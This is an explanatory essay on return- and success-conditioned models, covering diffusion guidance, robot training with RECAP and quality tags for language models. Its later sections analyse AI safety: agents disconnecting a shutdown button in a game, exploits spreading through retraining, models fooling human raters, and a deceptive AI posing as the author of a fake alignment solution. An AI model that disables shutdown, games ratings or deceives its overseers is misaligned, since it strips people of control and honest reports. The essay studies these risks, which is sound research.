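A *diffusion model* turns random noise into an image or an action by removing the noise in small steps. Ajay, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, used one to generate whole sequences of future states, conditioned on a high return. They strengthened the condition with *classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generation.

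Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, applied guidance to single actions, with a much smaller network. They train the network to predict actions both with and without a label for good actions, by leaving out the label on 10 percent of examples. At each step of noise removal, the program compares the two predictions and follows

prediction without label + w × (prediction with label − prediction without label)

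A *guidance weight* w of 0 gives plain imitation and a weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. Higher weights exaggerate the difference that the label makes. With exact predictions, the resulting policy is

P(action) ∝ P(action in the data) × P(label | state, action)^w

For the courier at the shop, a weight of 3 raises the footpath's share from 18 to 47 percent, the same increase as three rounds of retraining would produce. Engineers can change the weight after training, whereas most methods that balance imitation against reward need a new training run for each setting.

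Frans and colleagues prove that any positive weight gives a policy at least as good as the behaviour policy if the label's probability rises with the action's advantage. A higher weight is not always better, however. In the card game, guidance raises the random players' success rates to a power, so a weight of 3 turns odds of 1 to 2 against opening with a diamond into 1 to 8. The player then wins 56 percent of games, down from 67 percent at a weight of 1. Three rounds of retraining, which also corrects the incoherence, would have raised the win rate to 83 percent.

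In one set of tests, researchers conditioned on a goal, such as a place in a maze, and trained no value function. They compared a weight of 3 with ordinary goal conditioning on 24 simulated tasks. The higher weight improved the score on 17 tasks, left it unchanged on four and lowered it on three. Success rose from 4 to 30 percent in the largest maze for a moving point, and from 13 to 37 percent in a task where a robot arm used camera images to move a cube. Several of the other gains were only one or two percentage points, and neither version could solve the hardest puzzles.

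In a second set, a learned value function labelled an action good if its advantage was at least zero. Exact conditioning would then give the same policy at every positive guidance weight, because the label's probability is either 0 or 1, and raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged. Higher weights still helped, probably because the network separates good actions from bad ones imperfectly and guidance increases that separation. Guidance succeeded 50 percent of the time at fitting a square nut onto a peg. Advantage-weighted regression, which imitates actions in proportion to the exponential of their advantage, succeeded 16 percent of the time with the same value function and a diffusion policy. In a large point maze, advantage-weighted regression did better, with 98 percent against 75 percent for guidance.

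Too much guidance pushes the model toward behavior that the data do not contain. Frans and colleagues found that performance rose with the guidance weight up to a point and then broke down. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) found the same problem on real robots trained by Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. High weights pushed actions to the edge of what the model had learned and could make the arms move too aggressively. They kept the weight at 1 by default and used 1.5 to 2.5 where guidance helped.

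### Robots conditioned on beating expectations

The π∗0.6 model is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Amin and colleagues' training method, RECAP, adds a label to each recorded action that states whether the action worked out better than expected. Computing the label takes four steps:

1. A person marks each episode as a success or a failure. Every step costs one point, and a failure costs a large penalty on top.
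2. A value network learns to predict the return-to-go from the images and the instruction. If success is certain, the return-to-go is minus the number of steps remaining.
3. The program estimates each action's advantage as the rewards over the next 50 steps, plus the predicted value at the end of them, minus the predicted value at the start.
4. Actions with an advantage above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive" in the model's input, and the rest get "Advantage: negative".

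Suppose the value network predicts that a shirt will take another 3,000 steps. If it predicts only 2,900 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, because the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot instead drops the shirt during those 50 steps and the estimate rises to 3,200, the advantage is −250.

The policy trains on both good and bad actions, each with its label, and when the policy runs, the program always supplies the positive label. The value network isn't used then, so choosing an action takes no longer than it would without RECAP.

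The threshold determines how high an action's estimated advantage must be for the action to count as positive. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40 percent of the robot's own actions qualified. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot already succeeded but worked slowly, they lowered the share to 10 percent. Selecting the top tenth by estimated advantage resembles quantilization, but one threshold applies to the whole task, so the share of positive actions can vary between states.

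These labels remove most luck, but a lucky slip of the cloth within the 50 steps still counts in the action's favor. The value estimate averages over anything that happens later. In the first stage of training, on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, the researchers instead subtracted the predicted value from the whole episode's recorded return, which leaves all the later luck in the label. They found that this noisier estimate worked well with so much varied data. The value network learns from complete returns, so RECAP needs no dynamic programming.

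Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. Their main baseline was the same model fine-tuned on human demonstrations of each task. For espresso, they added 414 episodes in which the robot worked alone and 429 in which a person stepped in to correct it. The number of successful drinks per hour more than doubled, and the failure rate fell by about half. Gains were similar for varied laundry. Success rates exceeded 90 percent on every task except varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours.

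Some of the improvement came from the people who corrected the robots, because the researchers labelled every correction positive regardless of its estimated advantage. The T-shirt task gives stronger evidence for conditioning because its two rounds used only the robot's own attempts. The first round raised success above 90 percent, and after both rounds the robot folded 50 percent more garments per hour. With the same data, neither advantage-weighted regression nor PPO, a policy-gradient method, improved much on the baseline.

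In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position that often made the baseline fail. After two rounds it succeeded 97 percent of the time. Amin and colleagues describe this as learning without human corrections, but the appendix to their 2025 paper lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The conference version of *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) keeps the claim that the robot learned entirely from its own attempts.

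Other robot models use different labels. According to *ALIGN* (2026), the χ0 model directly predicts how much better one moment of a task is than another, then reduces the answer to a yes-or-no label. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues label each training episode with its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and mark the segments in which the robot made a mistake. An engineer can then ask for a fast episode of the highest quality. The paper reports that the model matched specialist models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, without extra training on the task. Part of its training data came from agents that reinforcement learning had already improved, so the model could imitate the results of that earlier training.

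### Two outside tests of the robot method

Other researchers have found smaller gains from RECAP. In *SimPT* (2026), RECAP raised the average success rate on seven simulated tasks from 66.6 to 76.5 percent.

That work also identified a weakness in the labels. RECAP trains its value network on the same episodes the network later evaluates. In the extreme case, the network memorizes how each episode ended and predicts the exact number of steps left. Every action in a successful episode then has an advantage of zero, because each step matches the network's prediction. A revised version, designed to counter this overfitting and smooth out brief fluctuations in the value estimates, reached 79.4 percent.

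*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) compares RECAP on real robots with a form of filtered cloning, in which operators mark each episode as a success or a failure and the policy learns only from the successes. When a robot fails, the filtered cloning method takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end, searches the successful episodes for similar moments, and trains on those moments more often. Failures therefore influence training, although the policy never imitates the failed actions.

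Packaging a phone had the most stages of the five tasks. Each policy in the table made 120 attempts on robots that had supplied no training data.

| Policy for packaging a phone | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting policy, trained on demonstrations and corrections | 79.2% |
| One round of RECAP | 75.0% |
| Cloning successes, sampled evenly, 16 robots | 64.2% |
| Cloning successes, guided by failures, 16 robots | 86.7% |
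| Cloning successes, guided by failures, 96 robots | 98.3% |

RECAP had 90 successes and the starting policy had 95, a difference too small to show that RECAP did harm. The comparison also favored the cloning method because it kept collecting new episodes with updated policies, while RECAP had a single round. Across all five tasks, success rates averaged about 86 percent for RECAP, 81 percent for the starting policies and 97 percent for failure-guided cloning.

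Training on evenly sampled successes made the policy worse, even though Russo's theorem rules this out for exact conditioning. The robots' successes probably contained too few examples of the difficult moments for the network to learn them well. With only eight robots, even the failure-guided version performed worse than its starting policy. The 96-robot run collected 9,834 episodes in a day, so the search had far more successful recoveries to find.

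### Asking a language model for good text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, put a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence of a language model's training text. An automatic scorer chose the tag, for example by measuring how offensive the sentence was. When the model later generated text, they supplied the "good" tag. This cut the rate of undesirable text up to tenfold and left the model's other abilities largely intact.

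The task suits conditioning. Text generation is deterministic, so luck does not affect the outcome. Good return coverage is also easy to get, because the tag specifies inoffensive text, which most ordinary text already is. The model still learns about language from the bad sentences, which it could not do if the developers had deleted them.

A tag carries only one bit. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) instead conditions on written comments, such as a remark that some code is correct, efficient and compact. The model trains on answers paired with the comments they received, and a user can then request an answer that would earn a positive comment. The target distribution follows the success-conditioning formula, with praise as the success. The same distribution maximizes reward under a KL penalty of strength 1 if the reward is the logarithm of the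 probability of praise. The shift can be small. If two answers are equally common and reviewers praise one 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, the conditioned model still gives the weaker answer 36 percent of the time.

The reliability of praise also depends on the reviewer's judgment. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained to respond to written criticism may learn to follow it even when it is wrong.

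### Training on optimal actions instead

A predictor needs no success condition if all its training targets are good. Lee and colleagues contrast their model with another game-playing transformer of the same period, which learned only from near-optimal play and took a recording of expert play as its prompt.

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) train the Decision-Pretrained Transformer to predict the optimal action in an unfamiliar task from a record of past actions and results, even when those actions were poor. In use, the agent's choices improve as its own experience fills the record, without further training of the network.

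In the earlier example of five slot machines, one failed play on machine 3 lowers the chance that it is the best from 1 in 5 to 1 in 13. A perfectly trained network predicts "machine 3" with that probability, and sampling from its predictions gives Thompson sampling. The model that treated its own choice as an expert's would assign machine 3 a probability of 1 in 3.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer avoids this delusion because the plays in its training records come from an agent that does not know which machine is best, so the network can learn this only from the results. Luck and incoherence do not distort its targets because the optimal action is defined by average results, assuming the best later choices.

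This approach works only if someone knows the optimal action in every training task. Engineers know it for simulated slot machines because they set the odds. No one can specify it for each movement in folding a shirt, so Amin and colleagues rely on estimates of which recorded movements were better than usual.

### What the successful systems have in common

Each of these systems pairs an informative condition with data that contain good behavior, and each has some protection against luck.

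| System | Condition | Source of good behavior | Protection against luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | High but plausible return | Later stages of other agents' training | Nearly deterministic games |
| Guided diffusion with goals | Reaching a given state | Recordings that pass through many states | Mostly deterministic simulators |
| π∗0.6 | Better progress than expected | Demonstrations, corrections and its own attempts | Learned value estimates |
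| Language model with quality tags | "Good" tag | Most ordinary text | Deterministic text generation |

Repeated rounds helped most on the long robot tasks. When Amin and colleagues trained a robot to assemble boxes, the number of boxes it completed per hour fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. One round also failed to improve phone packaging. The first two systems in the table used only one round, but they learned from much larger or more varied collections of behavior.

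The best results exceed the typical performance in the training data because the models combine good choices more reliably than the recorded agents did. The phone-packaging policy's success rate was 23 percentage points higher than that of people operating the same robots by remote control. In several Atari games, the best three episodes by Lee and colleagues' model beat the highest score in its training data. A return-conditioned model can therefore exceed the best recorded score, as long as training has made the necessary moves likely.

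## How the training distribution restrains a conditioned agent

Harmful actions that the recorded agents almost never took also tend to stay rare after conditioning. Some writers on AI safety therefore consider conditioned predictors safer than optimizers, which take a rare action whenever it offers even a slight advantage.

### The shutdown game

Douglas's *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* illustrates the argument with an Atari game. (A system is *corrigible* if it does not resist when people try to correct it or shut it down.) A player tries to get a high score while a supervisor watches. In 1 percent of games, the supervisor presses a button that stops the player and sets the score to zero. The player can disconnect the button without penalty. An optimizer disconnects it at once in every game, because doing so removes a small risk of scoring zero.

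A conditioned predictor's behavior depends on the recorded players. Suppose that in 10,000 games, 100 players disconnected the shutdown button, and that everyone who escaped shutdown got a high score. The supervisor stopped 99 of the other 9,900 players, leaving 9,801. Players who disconnected the button therefore account for 100 of the 9,901 high scores, so conditioning on a high score raises the rate of disconnection from 1 percent to 1.01 percent. If only half of the players in each group who escaped shutdown got a high score, the rate would still be 1.01 percent.

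The table varies the risk of shutdown. In the last column, each round of retraining the model on its own successes multiplies the odds of disconnecting by 1 ÷ (1 − risk of shutdown).

| Risk of shutdown | Disconnects after one round | Rounds until it usually disconnects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 458 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 44 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 7 |
| 90% | 9.2% | 2 |
| 99% | 50.3% | 1 |

A commenter on the essay concludes that decision transformers will rarely deal with rare threats but can learn to deal with rare bottlenecks. Nearly all agents survive a 1 percent threat without responding to it, so few of the successful examples show a response. If shutdown is almost certain, many of the agents that succeed will have disconnected the shutdown button.

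### What keeps the number small

The 1.01 percent figure holds only if disconnecting the button is unrelated to skill, and Douglas acknowledges that the argument relies on this. If the players who disconnected it were also ten times as likely to get a high score for other reasons, conditioning would raise the disconnection rate to about 9 percent, even with a 1 percent risk of shutdown.

The supervisor also has only one opportunity to press the button in this game. Another commenter suggests giving the supervisor an opportunity at every step. If the probability of a press were 1 percent at each of 300 steps, the risk would compound, and only about 5 percent of players who left the button connected would finish the game. Conditioning would then raise the share of players who disconnect it at the start from 1 percent to 17 percent.

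Douglas expects the result not to hold if the supervisor needs two successive actions to shut the player down, because the first would serve as a warning. If the second almost always followed, most players who saw the warning and still scored high would have disconnected the button in between, and the conditioned model would do the same.

The model can also disconnect the button at any move, so a 1 percent chance per move becomes a 63 percent chance over 100 moves. Douglas suggests sampling at a lower temperature, which here means raising each action's probability to a power and rescaling, so that common actions become more common. Squaring the probabilities would lower the chance to about 0.01 percent per move and 1 percent over 100 moves. Douglas expects this to do little harm to performance, but it would suppress useful rare actions as well as dangerous ones. For example, it would cut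 the courier's use of the footpath from 18 percent to 5 percent.

### The quantilizer bound

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers, which sample from the top fraction *q* of a trusted distribution, and showed that this multiplies the distribution's expected harm by at most 1/*q*. The bound limits how much a quantilizer can amplify rare harms. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the result.

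Suppose one action in 10,000 does a million dollars of damage and the rest do none, so the trusted distribution causes an average of 100 dollars of damage per action. In the worst case, every harmful action ranks near the top. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10 percent then picks a harmful action once in 1,000 times, for an average of 1,000 dollars. Sampling from the top 1 percent raises the average to at most 10,000 dollars. At the top 0.01 percent, every action could be harmful, so the guarantee no longer rules out an average of a million dollars.

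A quantilizer discards every action outside the top fraction *q*, which makes each remaining action 1/*q* times as likely as before, so no harm can become more than 1/*q* times as likely. Taylor also showed that quantilization gives the best expected score of any method with the same guarantee. A quantilizer is unlikely to build a powerful optimizer if people rarely do, but a satisficer lacks this protection and might, since building one can be an effective way to get a good enough result.

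Conditioning on success has a similar limit, because the chance of success after an action cannot exceed 1. If one in ten recorded attempts succeeded, conditioning on success can make an action at most ten times as common. In the shutdown game with a 90 percent risk, 10.9 percent of players got a high score, and conditioning on a high score made disconnection 9.2 times as common, which is the limit. The limit is higher when the requested success is rarer, so conditioning on an outcome that occurs once in a million attempts can make an action up to a million times as common.

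Both limits apply to a single choice, and the increases in risk they allow can multiply over several choices. An agent that samples from the top half of the distribution at each of ten moves can make a harmful sequence up to 1,024 times as likely as it is under that distribution. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend heavily on the choice of trusted distribution. Exact conditioning avoids this compounding in a deterministic environment, where the limit covers the whole episode, but not when random events occur between moves.

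### Three ways to ask for a high score

Sam Marks's *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* compares three requests: a fixed score (like a satisficer), a high percentile (like a quantilizer) and exponential weighting (closer to an optimizer). The choice can matter a lot in a game with a bug, where ordinary play scores 5, good play scores 8, and exploiting the bug scores 20, but only one recorded player in 10,000 exploited it.

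| Request | Ordinary play | Good play | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% |
| A score of exactly 8 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A score in the top 10 percent | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Weight by the exponential of the score | 0.3% | 0.6% | 99.1% |

Marks favors the percentile version and is more nervous about the exponential one. If the request is moderate, human data can also supply restraints that are missing from the score. If the people in the data never knock over vases, a model that imitates their best episodes is unlikely to knock one over, even if the score doesn't account for vases. The method requires people who can demonstrate a safe way of doing the task, even if they do it badly. Marks thinks that is plausible for tending a kitchen or running a company but less so for managing a smart power grid.

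Conditioning on a fixed score does not always produce mild behavior, however. The writer Gwern points out in the comments that an agent with complete control over its score could guarantee the exact number requested, while normal play might land above or below it. Marks correctly replies that the model imitates past episodes with that score and does not try to make the score certain, but conditioning still favors strategies that hit the score more reliably. If normal play hits the exact target once in 1,000 games, conditioning can make a strategy that always hits it nearly 1,000 times as common. A strategy used by one player in a million would still account for only 0.1 percent of successes, but one used by one player in 1,000 would account for about half. Accepting a range of scores reduces this effect.

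A more basic problem with very high scores is that a model may earn them by fooling whoever assigns them. People who rate a model's answers have biases, and the highest-rated answers may be the ones that best exploit those biases. Conditioning on a very high rating selects those answers, just as reinforcement learning would. Conditioning on a rating that people regularly earn reduces the danger, but it also limits how much better than people the model can become.

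### Requests beyond the data

Another commenter on the shutdown game imagines asking for a score higher than any in the data. A model that had learned how shutdown works might infer that such a score requires disconnecting the button. Douglas replies that the model might still leave the button alone, because an action's probability after conditioning depends on how common it is as well as how useful it is. The commenter answers that usefulness outweighs rarity if a very high score is almost impossible with the button connected.

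The formula supports both, depending on the request. When disconnection barely improves the odds of reaching the requested score, its rarity keeps it unlikely. But when the requested score takes two hours to earn and the supervisor always ends the game after one, disconnection becomes likely however rare it is, unless its probability is zero. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments suggest that current networks often ignore unfamiliar targets or perform badly when given them. That offers little long-term protection, since a network that generalized better would be more likely to find the connection between disconnection and high scores.

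New situations cause problems even when the request is ordinary. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an ideal imitator must give some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take. The imitator weighs every computable hypothesis about how a person behaves, favoring those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a counterpart in which the person behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then starts maximizing reward.

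The second program is longer because it must also specify the event and the reward. If this takes 20 extra bits, the second program starts with about a millionth of the first program's weight. The two make the same predictions until the event happens, so earlier data can't change that ratio. When the event happens, the imitator still assigns a probability of about one in a million to reward-maximizing behavior.

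Cohen and colleagues' main concern is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which can turn that small chance into a near certainty for a modest, one-time penalty. More data helps extremely slowly because it uses up the simplest unprecedented events, but new ones that are almost as simple keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found with road conditions. When Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, with reinforcement learning, the tuned model exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behavior. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

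One round of conditioning amplifies the reward-maximizing hypothesis much less than repeated rounds do, if the requested outcome is ordinary. If normal behavior succeeds half the time, conditioning on success at most doubles the hypothesis's one-in-a-million probability. But if normal behavior succeeds only once in a million attempts, the hypothesis accounts for about half of the successes.

A trained network may rule out actions that never occurred even less strictly, because giving one of them a 1 percent probability adds only about 0.01 to the loss per prediction. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what a person would do. In theory this solves the problem, but the imitator is intractable to compute exactly, so they could not test it.

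### Small steps that add up

A commenter on Marks's essay points out that a series of human-looking actions can add up to a long-term policy unlike anything a human would do. A perfect predictor that sees the whole history avoids this under plain imitation. The probabilities of its successive actions multiply to the probability of the whole sequence, so a plan that almost no one followed remains improbable even if each step looks normal.

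Errors undermine this protection. If each step has a 1 percent chance of a strange action, at least one is likely within 100 steps, and the model then has to continue from a situation for which it has little data. Gwern gives the example of a robot that accidentally moves close to a vase. The people in the data stayed well away from vases, so the robot has no examples of how to back off. Marks also lists unfamiliar situations as a weakness, but is somewhat reassured that image and text models given nonsense still tend to produce normal-looking output.

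In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby suggests that the model could help correct its own drift. Developers would train it to respond to a recurring reminder by checking its recent output for errors or dangerous content. They could then measure how often long outputs stray from the intended behavior with and without the reminder. This relies on the checking model being honest, an assumption porby defends on separate grounds.

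### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The argument so far has covered how often a model takes dangerous actions. porby's *goal agnosticism* addresses whether the model has any goal of its own in taking them. Training rewards an ideal predictor only for the accuracy of its next prediction, given the input. That objective has no term for the shutdown button, so training gives the predictor no reason to protect or disable it. A return-to-go works like any other part of the input. It narrows the predictions to episodes that end well, but training never rewards the model for making an episode end well.

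The agent that the model predicts can still have goals. If most high scorers in the training data disconnected the button, an ideal predictor will predict that action and a program will carry it out. porby argues that the predictor will not exaggerate that action's probability to bring about some further result, because doing so would make its predictions less accurate. The predictor also has no reason to hide a dangerous plan from researchers who inspect its internal calculations.

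porby proposes a test for hidden goals. Researchers would cut recorded trajectories in half, have the model generate new second halves, and score the real and generated versions with many different reward functions. If the generated versions consistently earned more of some reward, the model's errors would be leaning towards a goal. No one can test every possible reward function, though some goals are likelier than others.

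The argument has a gap when predictions influence what they predict. If a model predicts its own later output, any prediction will be correct as long as the model then produces that output, so accuracy does not determine which output it predicts. porby also notes that training on a model's own output may be less stable than training on fixed data. He adds that an ideal predictor does not protect against a person who asks for something dangerous.

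Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop a formal version of the no-stake view in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their system estimates the probability that statements about the world are true. They train it only on a fixed dataset and never on the consequences of its earlier predictions. They also rewrite most text as a record of who claimed what, so a sentence in which someone wants power becomes evidence about that person rather than an example for the model to imitate.

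Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm despite a safety check on its answers. To cause such harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible predictors do that, and nothing in the training favors them. The paper argues that such predictors are rare but does not measure how rare, and it specifies what the rewriting step must achieve but does not supply a program that achieves it. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

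The guarantee covers the predictor, but not necessarily every agent built from it. An earlier proposal for the system, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), limited its "actions" to computing the probabilities of answers, whereas a decision transformer's predictions are executed directly as actions. A decision transformer trained once on fixed data shares one of the system's protections, because the consequences of its predictions never affect its training. It loses that protection if it is retrained on its own successes.

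### How fast retraining changes behavior

Marks expects new behavior to spread slowly when a model trains on its own episodes, which would give people time to notice and stop it. The 458 rounds in the shutdown game support this, but how fast the behavior spreads depends on how much it improves the score.

Gwern doubts that the change would be slow. Suppose episodes score 100 on average, and the top 5 percent score above about 125, until one episode scores 10,000 by exploiting a bug. Gwern argues that a model that learns how its environment works could revise its entire estimate of the possible scores after that one episode and immediately switch to the exploit.

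Marks replies that an online decision transformer learns to imitate episodes stored in memory, and that the program calculates the target from those same episodes. If the memory holds 10,000 episodes, only one of the 500 in the top 5 percent uses the exploit, so a model that always used it would fail to predict the other 499.

For exact conditioning, Marks is right that the first update is small, since the model would use the exploit only 0.2 percent of the time. But if 10,000 new episodes then replaced the memory, about 20 would use the exploit, all of them in the top 500. The model would then use it 4 percent of the time, then 80 percent, and then 100 percent in the fourth round. Each request for the top 5 percent can make a behavior 20 times as common, so the quantilizer's limit offers little protection over repeated rounds.

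Marks suggests always drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human episodes. In the shutdown game with a 1 percent risk, this would hold disconnection at about 1.02 percent indefinitely, but with a 90 percent risk, disconnection would still climb to about 89 percent. Mixing in half human data roughly halves the frequency of a new behavior in each round, so the behavior still spreads if conditioning more than doubles its frequency. The exploit above would still take over by the fourth round.

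Gwern also raises the possibility that a model that understands language could learn about an exploit from someone's description or work it out from related data. The exploit might then be a likely continuation even if it never appeared in the model's own episodes.

### How a predictor explains an unlikely success

Luck in the environment can't mislead a model that only writes text, but asking for an impressive text changes what the model should infer about the unseen process that produced it. The model may then closely imitate someone who succeeded for the wrong reason.

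One such reason is chance. If a million people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about the future, about 977 will get them all right. If there are also 100 experts who are right 90 percent of the time, about 35 of them will too. A model asked to continue a perfect record should therefore mostly predict what a lucky guesser would say next, which is no better than a coin toss.

Cheating works similarly. Suppose that out of a million students, ten honestly earn a perfect score on a hard exam and 100 get one with stolen answers. A model conditioned on a perfect score then predicts a cheat 91 percent of the time. If 600,000 students pass honestly, a model conditioned on a pass predicts a cheat less than 0.02 percent of the time.

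*Conditioning Predictive Models* mainly discusses the risk that a model will predict text from an unwanted author. As AI systems improve, asking a model for outstanding work in any field becomes more likely to make it predict what an AI would write, and that AI might have harmful aims. In 1990, for example, an exceptionally strong chess game was most likely played by two exceptional humans, but by 2022 the most likely explanation was a computer. An early GPT-3.5 model, asked to continue an article about the future of AI, ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer", although its fine-tuning may have encouraged that answer.

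The danger grows as the requested outcome becomes less likely. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in 100,000 to people publishing a complete solution to AI alignment within a year, and one in 10,000 to a deceptive AI publishing a convincing fake. If the model is conditioned on an apparent solution having been published, it should predict the deceptive AI as the author about ten times out of eleven. Its imitation of such an author could be harmful even if the model itself is not especially intelligent. The model could also infer that the text is fiction or a parody, or that someone wrote the request to test it.

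Extra detail can rule out some of these explanations. If the training data label each text with its date and source, a developer can ask for an article from a reliable journal, which makes parody less likely. Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, but a deceptive AI might persuade people to write text that serves its goals. If a developer feeds one impressive answer back in to get a still more impressive one, the result is even harder to attribute to people, because a year's worth of research would have appeared overnight.

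*Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends asking a model for less. A developer can make increasingly ambitious requests and stop when the answers no longer improve, since going further adds risk without adding ability. Decision transformers suit this approach because the developer chooses the exact level of performance to request, but the developer can also easily request a level far above any in the training data.

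## Whether the failures show that no optimizer is inside the network

In the gambling game, a perfect predictor conditioned on a return of 1 takes a losing gamble a third of the time, although a safe action always returns 1. An optimizer would never gamble there. Such failures are strong evidence about the answers a conditioned predictor gives, but much weaker evidence about how it computes them, so they only weakly support the inference that it matches a distribution without optimizing for anything.

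### What the failures establish

The gamble follows from the conditioning formula. Paster et al. and Douglas et al. both stress that neither more data nor a larger model fixes these failures. If the network were a poor optimizer, more training should make it gamble less. So a well-trained return-conditioned model is not an optimizer in the sense used so far.

That conclusion is about the probabilities the network gives for each input. An *inner optimizer* would be a process inside the network that compares possible actions by their results and selects the best, as one step in computing the output. Training penalizes the network only when its probabilities don't fit the data, so any internal process that produces the right probabilities gets the same loss.

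### One answer from several programs

At least three programs would give the correct answer to a request for a return of 1. One could look up the stored probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Another could simulate many plays, keep those that paid 1, and count the actions in them. A third could calculate that the actions return −5, −2.5 and 1 on average, identify the safe one as best, and still output 1/3 and 2/3 because that is the accurate prediction.

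The third program does unnecessary work if the recorded players chose at random. But suppose half of them chose at random and the other half calculated the average payoffs and always played safe. To predict this mixture in a game with unfamiliar payoffs, a network would have to calculate the averages too. Of all recorded plays, 1/12 are small gambles that paid 1 and 2/3 are safe actions, which also paid 1. A perfect predictor asked for 1 therefore takes the small gamble one time in nine. When asked for 5, it always takes the large gamble, because only random players won 5. The network can therefore make either bad bet even though it does the calculation needed to avoid them.

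Douglas and colleagues draw on a similar view of language models, in which a model acts as a weighted mixture of all the agents that could have produced the text so far. If some of those agents plan, their planning would take place inside the network but affect the output only in proportion to their weight in the mixture.

The losing gamble is evidence against an inner optimizer that seeks high returns and controls the network's output. An optimizer that helps the network predict could still be present, because the network would gamble equally often with or without it.

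Even the function has more than one correct description, since Russo's trust-region result presents conditioning on success as a limited form of optimization.

### What a competent agent must encode

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, anyone who can query it can estimate the probabilities of its environment's responses to actions. The agent's policy therefore encodes a model of the environment, however the agent was designed or trained.

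In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a courier can either leave by the left gate and then be on time for at most *k* of the next 20 footpath trips, or leave by the right gate and be on time for more than *k*. If 80 percent of footpath trips are on time, a competent courier chooses the right gate for every *k* up to 15 and the left gate from 16 upwards. An observer can infer the 80 percent from the switch at 16 out of 20, without asking the courier for an estimate.

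The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. For every goal with up to *n* successive parts, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in a recovered probability P is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

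With P = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 parts, that is about 6 percentage points. The assumptions can probably be relaxed. In an environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents they trained failed completely at some goals.

Conditioned policies choose their actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, and to agents that see only part of the state, provided that δ is below 1/2. The method fails at 1/2 because an agent could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin, and its choices would then reveal nothing.

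A pure distribution-matcher can meet this condition. Suppose the recorded couriers wander at random, and let F be the chance that the left-gate option works out. A predictor conditioned on success leaves by the left gate with probability F, so it succeeds with probability F² + (1 − F)². The best policy succeeds with probability F or 1 − F, whichever is larger. On these goals, the predictor falls short of the best policy by at most about 17 percent, well under the limit. Its policy therefore encodes the environment's odds even though the predictor never optimizes.

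So we can't use the theorem to determine whether a network contains an optimizer. Richens and colleagues say that it proves a model is present in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Cifuentes adds that an agent can achieve the goals in the partial-view proof by making a good first choice and then moving almost entirely at random.

The theorem also does not cover a network that has learned only the gambling game, because that game has only one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for goals decided by the next step even if its policy puts no useful bound on the environment's probabilities.

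### Inside a small decision transformer

Joseph Bloom's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* takes a more direct approach by looking inside a network. The model moves through a small grid towards a goal square while obstacles move at random. It earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal, with less for slower arrivals. If it hits a wall or an obstacle, it loses 1 point and the episode ends. The model was trained on the learning history of a reinforcement learning agent.

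The model had a single layer with two attention heads, which move information between tokens, followed by a small feed-forward network. It saw only the current view and the return-to-go. Its behavior depended on the return that Bloom requested:

| Return requested | Avoids walls | Avoids obstacles | Avoids the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | yes | no | yes |
| 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.9 | yes | yes | no |

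An observer might describe the model as trying to lose, to stall or to win. Bloom looked for the source of each behavior by *ablation*, replacing one component's output with its average. Ablating one attention head made the model conditioned on a return of −1 enter the goal from above, which it normally did not do. Ablating the other head made the model conditioned on 0.9 walk into obstacles. Ablating the feed-forward network made the model conditioned on −1 approach the goal from the left.

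The head that avoids obstacles seems to switch between two inputs. When the square ahead is empty, it attends to the return-to-go, and a high return makes the agent more likely to move forward. When something is in the way, it attends to the view instead, which makes the agent less likely to move forward. Bloom summarizes the model as a set of rules that map a return and a feature of the view to an action. None of these rules requires the model to compare sequences of moves.

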